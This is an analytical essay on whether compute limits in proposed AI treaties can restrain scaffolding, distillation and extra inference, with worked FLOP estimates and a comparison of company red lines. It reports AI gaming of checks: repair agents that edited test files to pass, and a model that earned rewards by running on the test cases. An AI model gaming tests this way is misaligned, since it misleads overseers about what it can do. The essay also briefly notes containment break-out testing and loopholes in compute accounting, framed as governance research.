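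The data are too noisy to show whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round. Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents on at most 200 SWE-bench tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while the average gain per round was less than half a point. Gains in percentage points also have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Measuring the compute-equivalent gain, or the length of task that an agent can complete, would avoid this second problem.

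A longer experiment would need at least ten rounds, each with the same budget, and new held-out tasks after every round. It would also need several independent runs, and a comparison in which the original agent spends the same computation on extra attempts. A useful measurement from *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) is the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, before and after the search. If the original agent already solves the same tasks given enough attempts, the search has made it more reliable but has not extended what it can do.

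By Xu's figures, testing one scaffold once on the held-out tasks cost about $780 with Sol, and the 95% confidence interval on the total gain still ran from 1.5 to 8.6 points. At roughly that rate, three runs of ten rounds with ten times as many tasks would cost about $240,000, nearly all of it for testing. That is a lot for a university group but little for a government or an AI company.

Researchers could also test for compounding more directly by saving the agent after rounds 0, 10, 20 and so on, then having each version improve a fresh copy of the original agent on the same fixed budget. If the later versions achieved no more than the first, the search would only be accumulating fixes. If they achieved more, but by a smaller margin each time, the agents' ability to improve scaffolds would be levelling off. If the margin kept growing over many rounds and on unfamiliar tasks, a ban on training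 would leave open a route to much more capable systems.

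## Turning scaffolded work into new weights

A scaffold's gains normally stay outside the model. But every run produces a trajectory, and a developer can train a model on the successful ones so that it no longer needs the scaffold for some tasks. Researchers call this distillation. It could lead to repeated gains, because the improved model can go back into the scaffold and generate better trajectories. Because distillation changes the weights, a training limit covers it.

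### The cycle

For a coding agent, one round might go like this.

1. The scaffolded model attempts a large set of programming tasks, many times each.
2. An answer checker picks out the runs that succeeded.
3. The developer cleans up these trajectories, for example by cutting dead ends.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model to predict the remaining text, token by token.
5. The new model goes into the scaffold and attempts harder tasks.

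A model that solves a task once in twenty attempts can learn from that success to solve it more often. The model wrote the training text itself, so the new information comes from its tools and from the checker, which identifies the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is a variant in which the developer scores every run and adjusts the weights to make the text of high-scoring runs more likely.

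A checker's mistakes do more damage in training than in a search for a single answer, because the model learns to repeat the bad work that the checker accepts. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) examined 550 attempts to repair real software. Of the 411 that passed the official tests, only 205 had changed only the product's own code and left no stray file links behind. Another 48 of them had edited test files. One failed attempt fixed both of its target faults but broke two of 123 other features, so a developer who tested only for the original faults would have trained the model on it.

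### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest success of this cycle is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Ord uses it to explain what might be possible with language models.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move and how likely the current player is to win. It can play using these estimates alone. The program also has a search procedure that explores sequences of moves, calling the network thousands of times to decide which ones to explore further. This search is a kind of scaffold, and the network plays much better with it.

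DeepMind started with a random network. In each round, two copies of the network, both using search, played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's move preferences and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round's search better, which produced better training targets for the network.

After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days it plateaued, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the network with search reached 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Distillation had made the network a very strong player even without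 search, at 3,055, about the level of a human professional, but search still added more than 2,100 points at the end of training.

Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine the winner exactly, a computer can play millions of games, and looking further ahead nearly always improves a player's moves. Few tasks people give language models have all three properties.

### Attempts with language models

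In Ord's version for language models, a developer has a model reason at length over a vast number of calls, then trains a new model to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. The developer repeats the process with each new model. If this worked, the final model would be very capable without using extra computation per task, so a limit on inference would not constrain it. Each round might also be much shorter than the gap between major training runs.

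Ord is far from sure it would work. The gains might level off quickly, each round might need a model with more weights than the last, or the engineering might take years. It might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) tested a system that can change both a model's scaffold and its weights. A supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the trajectories of a working model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and based on them either rewrites its scaffold or trains it. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation. On all three tasks in the study, the supervisor improved the scaffold until progress stalled and then switched to training.

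| Task and measure | First scaffold | Improved scaffold | Improved scaffold and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (runtime in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The graphics-chip result is the most impressive, since training made the program twelve times faster after changes to the scaffold had achieved little. The legal result is less reliable because, during training, the model earned its rewards by writing classification programs that ran on the test cases themselves. The 70.1% figure therefore probably overstates how well it would do on new cases.

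The gene-data result doesn't support the claim by Hebbar and colleagues that training adds knowledge "no prompt or scaffold can instil". The improvement came from two lines of code that remove negative values and round to whole numbers. Anyone could have added those lines to the scaffold, but the scaffold search hadn't found them. Hebbar and colleagues also don't report how much computation the training used, or what the scaffold search would have found with the same amount. Their results show that training can continue to improve an agent on a narrow task after a scaffold search has stalled, but they don't show a long series of rounds like the one that made AlphaGo Zero strong.

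Fan and Huang propose a similar cycle, in which a developer builds many scaffolds for a model, trains the model on the resulting trajectories and then rebuilds the scaffolds for the new model. They have carried out only the first part. They gave one model a single attempt at each of 100 programming tasks in each of 65 scaffolds. The model solved 50 tasks in the standard scaffold and 52 in the best alternative, but none in 23 of the alternatives. It solved 79 tasks in at least one scaffold, so the whole collection produced successful trajectories for 27 more tasks than the best single scaffold. However, the model solved 72 tasks in the standard scaffold when it had ten attempts at each, so much of the wider coverage may come from extra attempts.

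Fan and Huang produced 438 training records from 200 of the software-repair runs. Only 63 were clean examples for a model to copy. Most of the others were failures, flawed repairs or pairs of a better and a worse attempt, which can train a model to tell good work from bad. Fan and Huang did not train a model on any of the 438 records, so HELIX provides no evidence yet that the second half of the cycle works.

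### What a student can absorb

AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well on its own as it did with search. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that this kind of gap is often unavoidable. They call the scaffolded model the teacher and the model trained on its trajectories the student, and they test the student without the scaffold.

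The first experiments used tiny models with 0.68 million weights, which had to complete strings of nested brackets or solve small box-pushing puzzles. The teacher was a model with a scaffold that let it search and backtrack. Students the same size as the teacher's model scored well below the teacher. More trajectories, longer training and different trajectory formats did not close the gap.

Three other changes did narrow or close the gap. Larger students eventually matched and then overtook their teachers. A simpler scaffold, which deletes a fixed number of tokens after an error and tries again, was easier to learn. A student of the same size matched it on familiar kinds of problems. Writing out more reasoning also helped. On 20-step calculations, the model matched the scaffolded version once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

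The theory behind this covers problems like finding a route through a city of one-way streets. A scaffold can solve such a problem using a model that only determines whether a street leads from one junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, queries the model about the streets out of each, and adds any new junctions to the list. With N junctions, this takes at most N² queries. A student model without the scaffold has to determine from the whole map whether any route exists, and its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence.

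Gai and colleagues prove that no such student can get the right answer for every map, even if it writes a short chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture, NL ⊄ TC⁰, which implies that circuits of fixed depth can't solve all problems of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover students that reason at length, as most leading models now do. It also doesn't show how often a student would fail on the maps people care about.

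An experiment with an ordinary language model suggests how large the gap can be. Gai and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, in a scaffold that writes many solutions to a competition mathematics problem and merges them in stages. The scaffold scored 43.6% using 85 calls to the model, while a single attempt by the original model scored about 31%. The best students of the same size reached about 36%, so they kept roughly two fifths of the scaffold's gain. A student with 4 billion weights did better than the teacher, though a larger model presumably starts out better at mathematics.

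In these results, a model working alone kept only part of a scaffold's gain, but that does not mean the cycle has to stop. A student that has absorbed two fifths of the gain can be put back into the scaffold, and the two together may outperform the original teacher. AlphaGo Zero kept improving this way, even though its network alone was always weaker than the network combined with search. Gai and colleagues did not test their students inside the scaffold.

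### What one round costs

Consider a model with 70 billion weights, and a developer who keeps one billion tokens of successful trajectories. By the formula for training computation, fine-tuning on them takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a twenty-fourth of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft treaty. But the developer also has to produce the trajectories. If the model writes 100 tokens for each one the developer keeps, it writes 10^11 tokens, at two operations per weight and token:

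2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Generating the data takes 33 times as much computation as training on it. If the rules count generation, that alone puts this round clearly above the monitoring line, but the round is far below the line if they count only training.

The ratio of generated to kept tokens matters too. For P weights, D kept tokens and k generated tokens for each one kept, the total is

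2 × P × D × (3 + k)

In this example, the total passes 10^22 when k is about 68. If all runs are about the same length, a ratio of 100 means that the model succeeds in 2% of its runs and the developer keeps half of the successes. Fan and Huang's agents did much better on software repairs, where about one run in three was both successful and clean. At that rate, the whole round would take less than 10^21 FLOP and stay below the threshold even if generation counted. A rule that counts generation would therefore mostly cover training on hard tasks, where successes are rare and the model has the most to learn from them.

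These calculations leave out the files and search results that an agent reads, which can add a lot of computation. They also assume that the model learns from its own trajectories. If a larger model generated the trajectories, producing them would take proportionally more computation.

### Three ways of counting

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four set thresholds, with absolute limits on training ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate absolute limit on further training of existing models, at 10^23 FLOP.

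The table compares that draft with the European Commission's guidelines and Aguirre's accounting rules. The 70-billion-weight model is assumed to have been trained originally on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rules | Is generating the data counted? | Is the training of a separate teacher counted? | Added by one round (FLOP) | Next line above the total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
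| Scher and colleagues | Apparently not | Apparently not | 4.2 × 10^20 | 10^22 (monitoring) |
| European Commission | Yes, unless the data are public | No | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10^25 (systemic risk) |
| Aguirre | Yes | Yes | 1.4 × 10^22 | 10^25 (registration) |

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run in a way that, read literally, covers the fine-tuning but not the earlier runs that produced the data, because those runs don't change the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning is less clear, since the model often generates its attempts and learns from them in one continuous process, and a regulator could reasonably count all of it as training. The draft's restrictions on research into training methods might also cover a much better way to distil trajectories.

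The Commission's strict count of generated data, which includes discarded samples, applies only when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the weights. The strict count excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the web. This exception would apparently let a developer publish its trajectories and leave the computation used to generate them out of the total.

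Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the result, stopping only where a person made a significant change to the input. A run that an automatic checker rejects would count, because the developer would have trained on it if it had succeeded. Models that people train and then discard on their own judgement do not count. A company might argue that the same exception should cover trajectories that people reject, and hire people to sort them.

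Aguirre also counts the computation used to train the teacher in the student's total. Otherwise a developer could train a small new model on the work of a much stronger old one, and the total would leave out almost all of the computation behind that work. But the strict accounting hardly matters here, because the developer in the example could go through about 69,000 rounds before reaching Aguirre's absolute limit of 10^27 FLOP.

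Combining Aguirre's accounting with MIRI's thresholds would be much stricter. Any new model trained on the outputs of a model above 10^24 FLOP would inherit a compute total above the prohibition threshold. That would bar developers from using those older models' outputs to train new ones, but it would also create the problem that the Commission's exception avoids, because ordinary web text now includes a lot of AI output from unknown models.

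### Whether a training limit catches it

In principle, distillation brings scaffold gains under a training limit, because it changes weights and all three sets of rules cover such changes. But a single round can easily fall below the proposed thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the speed they assume for those chips, the fine-tuning in the example would take about seven hours and generating the data about ten days.

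MIRI's draft would limit a repeated cycle more effectively if it counted the compute used to generate training data and added up all the rounds that a model goes through. Ten rounds of the example would then total 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the limit on further training of older models. Without generation, the same ten rounds would total only 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold.

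Counting data generation as part of training would be hard to enforce, though, because generating data means running a model, which the draft permits. A company that sells a coding agent collects trajectories from its customers' ordinary work. If it later trains on them, the computation that produced them becomes part of a training run months after inspectors recorded it as permitted use. Inspectors would need to know where the training data came from as well as what the chips were doing.

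A training limit constrains developers more when they want a model to absorb a complicated scaffold fully. The experiments by Gai and colleagues suggest that this often requires a larger student model, and the limit is designed to prevent developers from training large models from scratch. The 70-billion-weight model in the example already took six times as much computation as MIRI would allow for a new one. But a developer could fine-tune a larger model that predates the rules, if its weights are public, on the smaller model's trajectories with a tiny fraction of that computation.

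## Could a scaffold alone carry a permitted model past a red line?

A scaffold can carry a permitted model past a red line if the model starts close enough to it. How close it must be varies widely, because comparisons so far put a scaffold's effect anywhere from almost nothing to 28 percentage points. By late 2026, some models had already reached a red line. OpenAI, for example, had judged that its model Astra, with the right tools, was already past the company's highest line for cyber attacks.

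### Where the companies draw the lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified those safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists thresholds alongside the protections Anthropic plans and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter ones if other developers don't.

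| Ability | Line | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
| AI research | Anthropic | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
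| Cyber attacks | OpenAI, High | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| Cyber attacks | OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model writes working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, High | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats |
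| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI, Critical | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, known weapons | The system significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, new weapons | The system replaces one of the few hundred world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |

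Two of OpenAI's Critical thresholds apply to a model together with its scaffold. The cyber attack threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", and the weapons threshold covers a model connected to laboratory equipment, so testing the model without its scaffold can't show that it is below either threshold.

Both companies measure help with weapons against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's line for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. So any dangerous help a scaffold adds still counts, even if people can already get similar help from other recent systems.

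The lines for AI research would be awkward to use in a halt, because parts of them measure cost or speed rather than ability. Suppose a group of agents can do a researcher's job at eight times the researcher's cost. The group has not reached the line under Anthropic's first test. If the price of running models then halves, the group will have reached it, even though nobody has changed the weights or the scaffold.

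Anthropic's second test depends on the pace of progress. In its example, training computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Progress at double speed would mean a factor of 81. If a treaty froze training computation, the whole factor of 81 would have to come from other sources, so the test might not be met even if the agents could do the work. OpenAI's test of how quickly a new generation of models arrives has the same problem, since a halt is supposed to prevent new generations. A government that borrowed these definitions would need to keep the parts about what a system can do and drop the parts about pace.

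### How the companies test, and how much room they leave

OpenAI's framework calls for testers to use the "best presently-available scaffolds", the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also consider what an attacker could add by fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds keep improving.

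This standard is sensible, but the main text gives no figure for the uncertainty. OpenAI sets pass marks for automated tests in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results along with other evidence. The group could leave a wide margin below the line or almost none.

The framework also provides for new tests when a new agentic system substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it, or when an existing model gets a major new feature. For scaffolds that outsiders build, OpenAI says only that it follows changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. A customer's scaffold could therefore take a model well beyond its tested ability before anyone had to test it again.

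OpenAI applied this version to Astra in September 2026, although the company was already replacing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get access. The reviewers consider what the model can reach as well as what it can do. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment, which tests a group of agents rather than a single copy. But these reviews follow the stages of a model's release, and most scaffolds for a model appear after the last stage. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch problems after that.

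Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to set a margin in advance. Its early policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer" between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic (2026) reports that its 2024 review found that tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

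If the six refers to training computation, the buffer was small. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one good technique could have used up nearly all of it before the developer trained a larger model.

By 2025 Anthropic had replaced the number with a judgement. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed it to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In the 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a line. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. A developer can account for future scaffolds in that argument, but two developers could make very different allowances for them and both claim that their arguments are strong.

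Some early evidence suggested that a small safety margin would be enough. In experiments with GPT-4 on 195 mostly easy agent tasks, OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. Adding better prompts, more tools and a trained reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step raised it only to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggested at the time that most of the gain comes from competent post-training and that scaffolds add little afterwards. But the tasks had little to do with dangerous abilities, and the experiments covered only a few techniques. Some comparisons in 2026 found larger gaps, so 8 points now looks too low for a general safety margin, though it may still be about right for some tasks.

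### Working out a margin

Suppose a government draws its red line at a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and a permitted model solves 30% of them in a basic scaffold. The model reaches the line if

starting score + scaffold gain ≥ 50

A permitted model that scores 30% would need 20 more points to reach a red line at 50%. A scaffold that added 28 points, the gap Starace measured for Claude Opus 4.7, would take it to 58%, but one that added almost nothing would leave it near 30%.

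The next table repeats the calculation for other starting scores. Its last column assumes that every gain from 0 to 28 points is equally likely. There is no evidence for that assumption, and it is used only to show how quickly the risk changes.

| Starting score (%) | Gain needed (points) | Chance of reaching the line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 11 |
| 30 | 20 | 29 |
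| 40 | 10 | 64 |
| 45 | 5 | 82 |

A model that starts below 22% stays under the line with any scaffold in this range, but one that starts at 45% needs only a modest improvement to cross it. Whether a given scaffold makes a permitted model break the rule therefore depends on the model's starting score.

The result also depends on how evaluators count crashed runs. If the crashed runs in Starace's experiment count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points instead of 28. The model that starts at 30% then ends at 44%, and any model that starts below 36% stays below the line. This choice would therefore change which models a government could permit.

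The margin should be wider to allow for measurement error. With 300 tasks, a score near 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 or 5 points either way. To be reasonably sure that a model's true score is below 22%, a regulator would want a measured score of about 17% or less.

The best argument for testing a model with a strong scaffold is that it reduces the unknown gain that later scaffolds could add. The 28-point gap is between the worst and best of three scaffolds, so an evaluator who starts with the best has already counted most of the difference. When Lee and colleagues ran an automated search from a strong hand-built scaffold, the search added less than 4 points. A model that scored 30% with a scaffold that good would need at least five such improvements to reach 50%.

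But the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. A margin would have to cover all the improvements people make in that time. If the first year of work on scaffolds adds 10 points and the gain then halves each year, the model that started at 30% never quite reaches the line. If each year instead adds 60% as much as the one before, the model crosses the line in the fourth year. Nobody can tell those two rates apart with present data, so a regulator would have to keep testing old models in new scaffolds for as long as the halt lasted.

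A test score is also only an indirect measure of whether a model has crossed the red line. Success on half of a set of laboratory tasks may matter little if the other half includes an essential step. But a success rate far below 50% may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly and see what works.

### Cyber attacks

Of the three abilities, cyber attack is probably the one a scaffold can improve most. Finding a flaw in a program involves running it, feeding it odd inputs, reading the errors and trying again, and a scaffold supplies the tools for all of this. The attacker can also check each attempt on a test copy of the software.

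In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Less than four weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It said that with "the right tools and access", the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

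Astra is not an example of a scaffold carrying a model past a red line, because it was a new model and OpenAI's first public assessment had already left open whether it should be rated Critical. A clean example would be a model that evaluators rated below a threshold and later above it, with the same weights, after changing only the prompts, tools or number of attempts. Companies have little commercial reason to look for such a case while stronger models keep replacing the old ones.

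GPT-5.6 Sol would make a good test case. It is rated High, which covers everything from just over that line to just under Critical, so we can't tell from the rating how good a scaffold it would need. The gap may be small, since a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets already has many of the necessary skills, or large, if the hardest systems require insights that Sol never has however often it tries. Evaluators could test this by giving Sol the best tools and a large budget on the tasks that led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical. If Sol solved most of them, the difference between the two models' ratings would depend on the scaffold.

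### Automated AI research

The evidence is more mixed for AI research. Scaffolds help with engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. Ríos-García and colleagues found that they help much less with forming and testing hypotheses. A scaffold could therefore plausibly take a good coding model past OpenAI's High line, which requires only the equivalent of a strong assistant for each researcher. Anthropic's definition involves replacing all of a company's researchers, which would take judgement that the scaffolds tested so far have not supplied.

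Models have been moving closer to these lines, however. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but said that this was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out and that the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If experts disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold with current scaffolds, no one can sensibly claim a 20-point margin for future ones.

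Crossing this line would also undermine a halt more than crossing the others. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had given its models for more than a year. After an upgrade to a better base model, the models began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar run of discoveries about how to train models is conceivable as early as 2027, and reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

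This forecast comes from a company that sells such models, and mathematics is easier to check than research on training, which depends on experiments. But if he is right, a permitted model in a good scaffold could find ways to train much stronger models within the permitted computation. MIRI's proposed research ban would therefore have to cover agents as well as people.

### Biological and chemical weapons

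A scaffold probably adds least to the simplest kind of help with weapons, which is explaining things to someone with basic training, because the quality of the explanation depends mostly on the model's knowledge and reasoning. Search and memory can fill gaps in that knowledge, but they don't teach a novice how to handle laboratory equipment.

Tools matter more for a system that acts on its own. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful information at each stage of making a weapon, and whether it can work directly with relevant tools, for example to order materials online. The second part of OpenAI's Critical line requires a system that can do the whole job with connected equipment. A model without tools cannot meet that requirement however it is prompted, but the same model might meet it if it controlled an automated laboratory. The scaffold would then include expensive machines and physical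 supplies, which a government can control more easily than software.

Hosted models are already close to the lower lines. OpenAI reports that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and Anthropic plans to keep or strengthen the filters and access controls it uses against known weapons. These models could be past the lower line even without a scaffold. If so, their safeguards have to work even when a scaffold lets an attacker automate many attempts to get around them.

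Anthropic said, when explaining the 2026 rewrite of its policy, that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 and that new risks arrived as models learned to browse, run code and use computers. Training and scaffolds both contributed to that change, so it doesn't show how much came from scaffolds alone.

### Which models a halt would leave in use

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described their treaty as preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". About ten months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cyber attacks. If governments sign the treaty a year after that description was written, "current" will refer to a different set of applications, which may not all be safe.

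The models in use under such a treaty would start from very different places:

- New models trained below 10^24 FLOP would be the weakest at first. Scher and colleagues expect them to be more capable than models trained with that much computation in 2025, perhaps much more, because data and algorithms will have improved before the treaty takes effect.
- Older models with released weights would often be stronger. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, four and five times what the treaty would allow for a new model.
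- The strongest would be the companies' own hosted models, including any that had already crossed a red line.

Companies may also have trained models that they decided not to release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a treaty permitted every model trained before a certain date, it would permit that one too, even though its developer had not judged it ready. Permitting only models already on sale would exclude it, but would also give companies a reason to rush releases before the deadline.

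Scaffolds therefore pose a different problem for each group. A small new model might start at 10% or 15% in the example above, and even a 28-point gain would leave it below the line. A model like GPT-5.6 Sol could start anywhere between the starting scores in the table. Whether a scaffold could carry Astra past the cyber line is no longer a question, and a halt that began in late 2026 would need rules for running Astra.

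Pachocki proposes a limit that might separate these models better than a date. It would use log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before any special training for particular tasks:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began solving the mathematics problems scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better.

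In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for a shared measure. He quotes a commentator from METR who prefers it to counting computation alone, because much of the progress comes from using computation more efficiently. A perplexity limit would catch a developer who trained a much better model with the same number of FLOP, but it would miss a scaffold, because tools and extra attempts leave the base model's predictions unchanged. Pachocki concedes a version of this point, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

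The measure could still help assess the underlying model. In Pachocki's view, training on large amounts of text gives a model latent abilities, and later techniques bring them out. If that is roughly right, a model with a poor score has fewer abilities for a scaffold to bring out, and a government could require a wider margin for models with better scores. Developers test on different texts, so they would first have to agree on a common set.

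Measuring a margin is useful only if a government can act on the result. If a new scaffold took a hosted model too close to a red line, the model's owner could restrict access or switch it off. No one can do that with gpt-oss-120B, because people already have copies of its weights. A released model therefore needs a large enough margin on the day of release to cover every scaffold that anyone will ever write for it.

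## Limits on computation per task

A permitted model would need a smaller margin below a red line if a government also limited the computation people may use to run it. Repeated attempts, long reasoning and groups of agents all take more inference compute, so one cap could restrict all of them. This would be a new kind of rule, since Ansari compared the existing training thresholds and found none that attaches an obligation to inference. To choose a cap, a government would first have to know how much training a given amount of inference can replace.

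### The exchange rate between training and inference

Ord offers a rule of thumb, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders = training orders + 0.7 × inference orders

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more. The exponent for the equivalent training compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. A model right at MIRI's prohibition line would then match one well above the EU's threshold.

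Under this rule, each tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 27 times as much inference compute to offset (1/0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude).

The 0.7 lies within a wide range. In a revised version of the essay, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that ten times the inference can be worth 3 to 10 times the training. Over four orders of magnitude, the same model could therefore end up anywhere from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28. Both versions draw on *Trading off compute in training and inference*, in which Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques for trading one kind of computation for the other. They expected each technique to save around one order of magnitude of training, but said they could not give precise numbers for the general case. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats this caution.

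*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, gives a newer measurement based on public test results. To reach 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million output tokens, while a group trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match Ord's rule almost exactly. But 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, so on these figures replacing training with inference takes fewer extra tokens than the post claims.

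The table sets these estimates beside those of Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

| Estimate | Extra inference (orders) | Training replaced (orders) | Training orders per inference order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, rule of thumb | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 2 to 3 | about 2 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
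| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. Ord took his figure partly from the 2023 study, and Villalobos worked on both that study and the later paper. Ruiloba Portilla's data are newer, but they come from different models rather than one model at different budgets. The training totals for most closed models are also estimates.

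The exchange rate can also change if developers plan to sample many answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best use of a training budget then shifts towards a smaller model trained on more text, because each answer from a smaller model takes less compute. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP of training would have a strong reason to build such a model, and a regulator who had measured the exchange rate on older models would then underestimate it.

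### Where extra inference stops helping

Ord's formula has no upper limit, but extra computation helps real models only up to a point. Once a model has solved the problems it can solve, further attempts mostly produce more wrong answers for the checker to reject. Longer reasoning helps a model that makes careless mistakes or skips steps, but it won't reliably supply an idea the model lacks.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that gains from extra inference compute usually plateau after two to three orders of magnitude. If that is right, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with about 10^26 FLOP on most tasks but will not improve further however long it runs, and the last of Ord's four orders of magnitude adds little. Gains continue further in mathematics and coding because software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise describes a trade-off between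 training and inference compute that works within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

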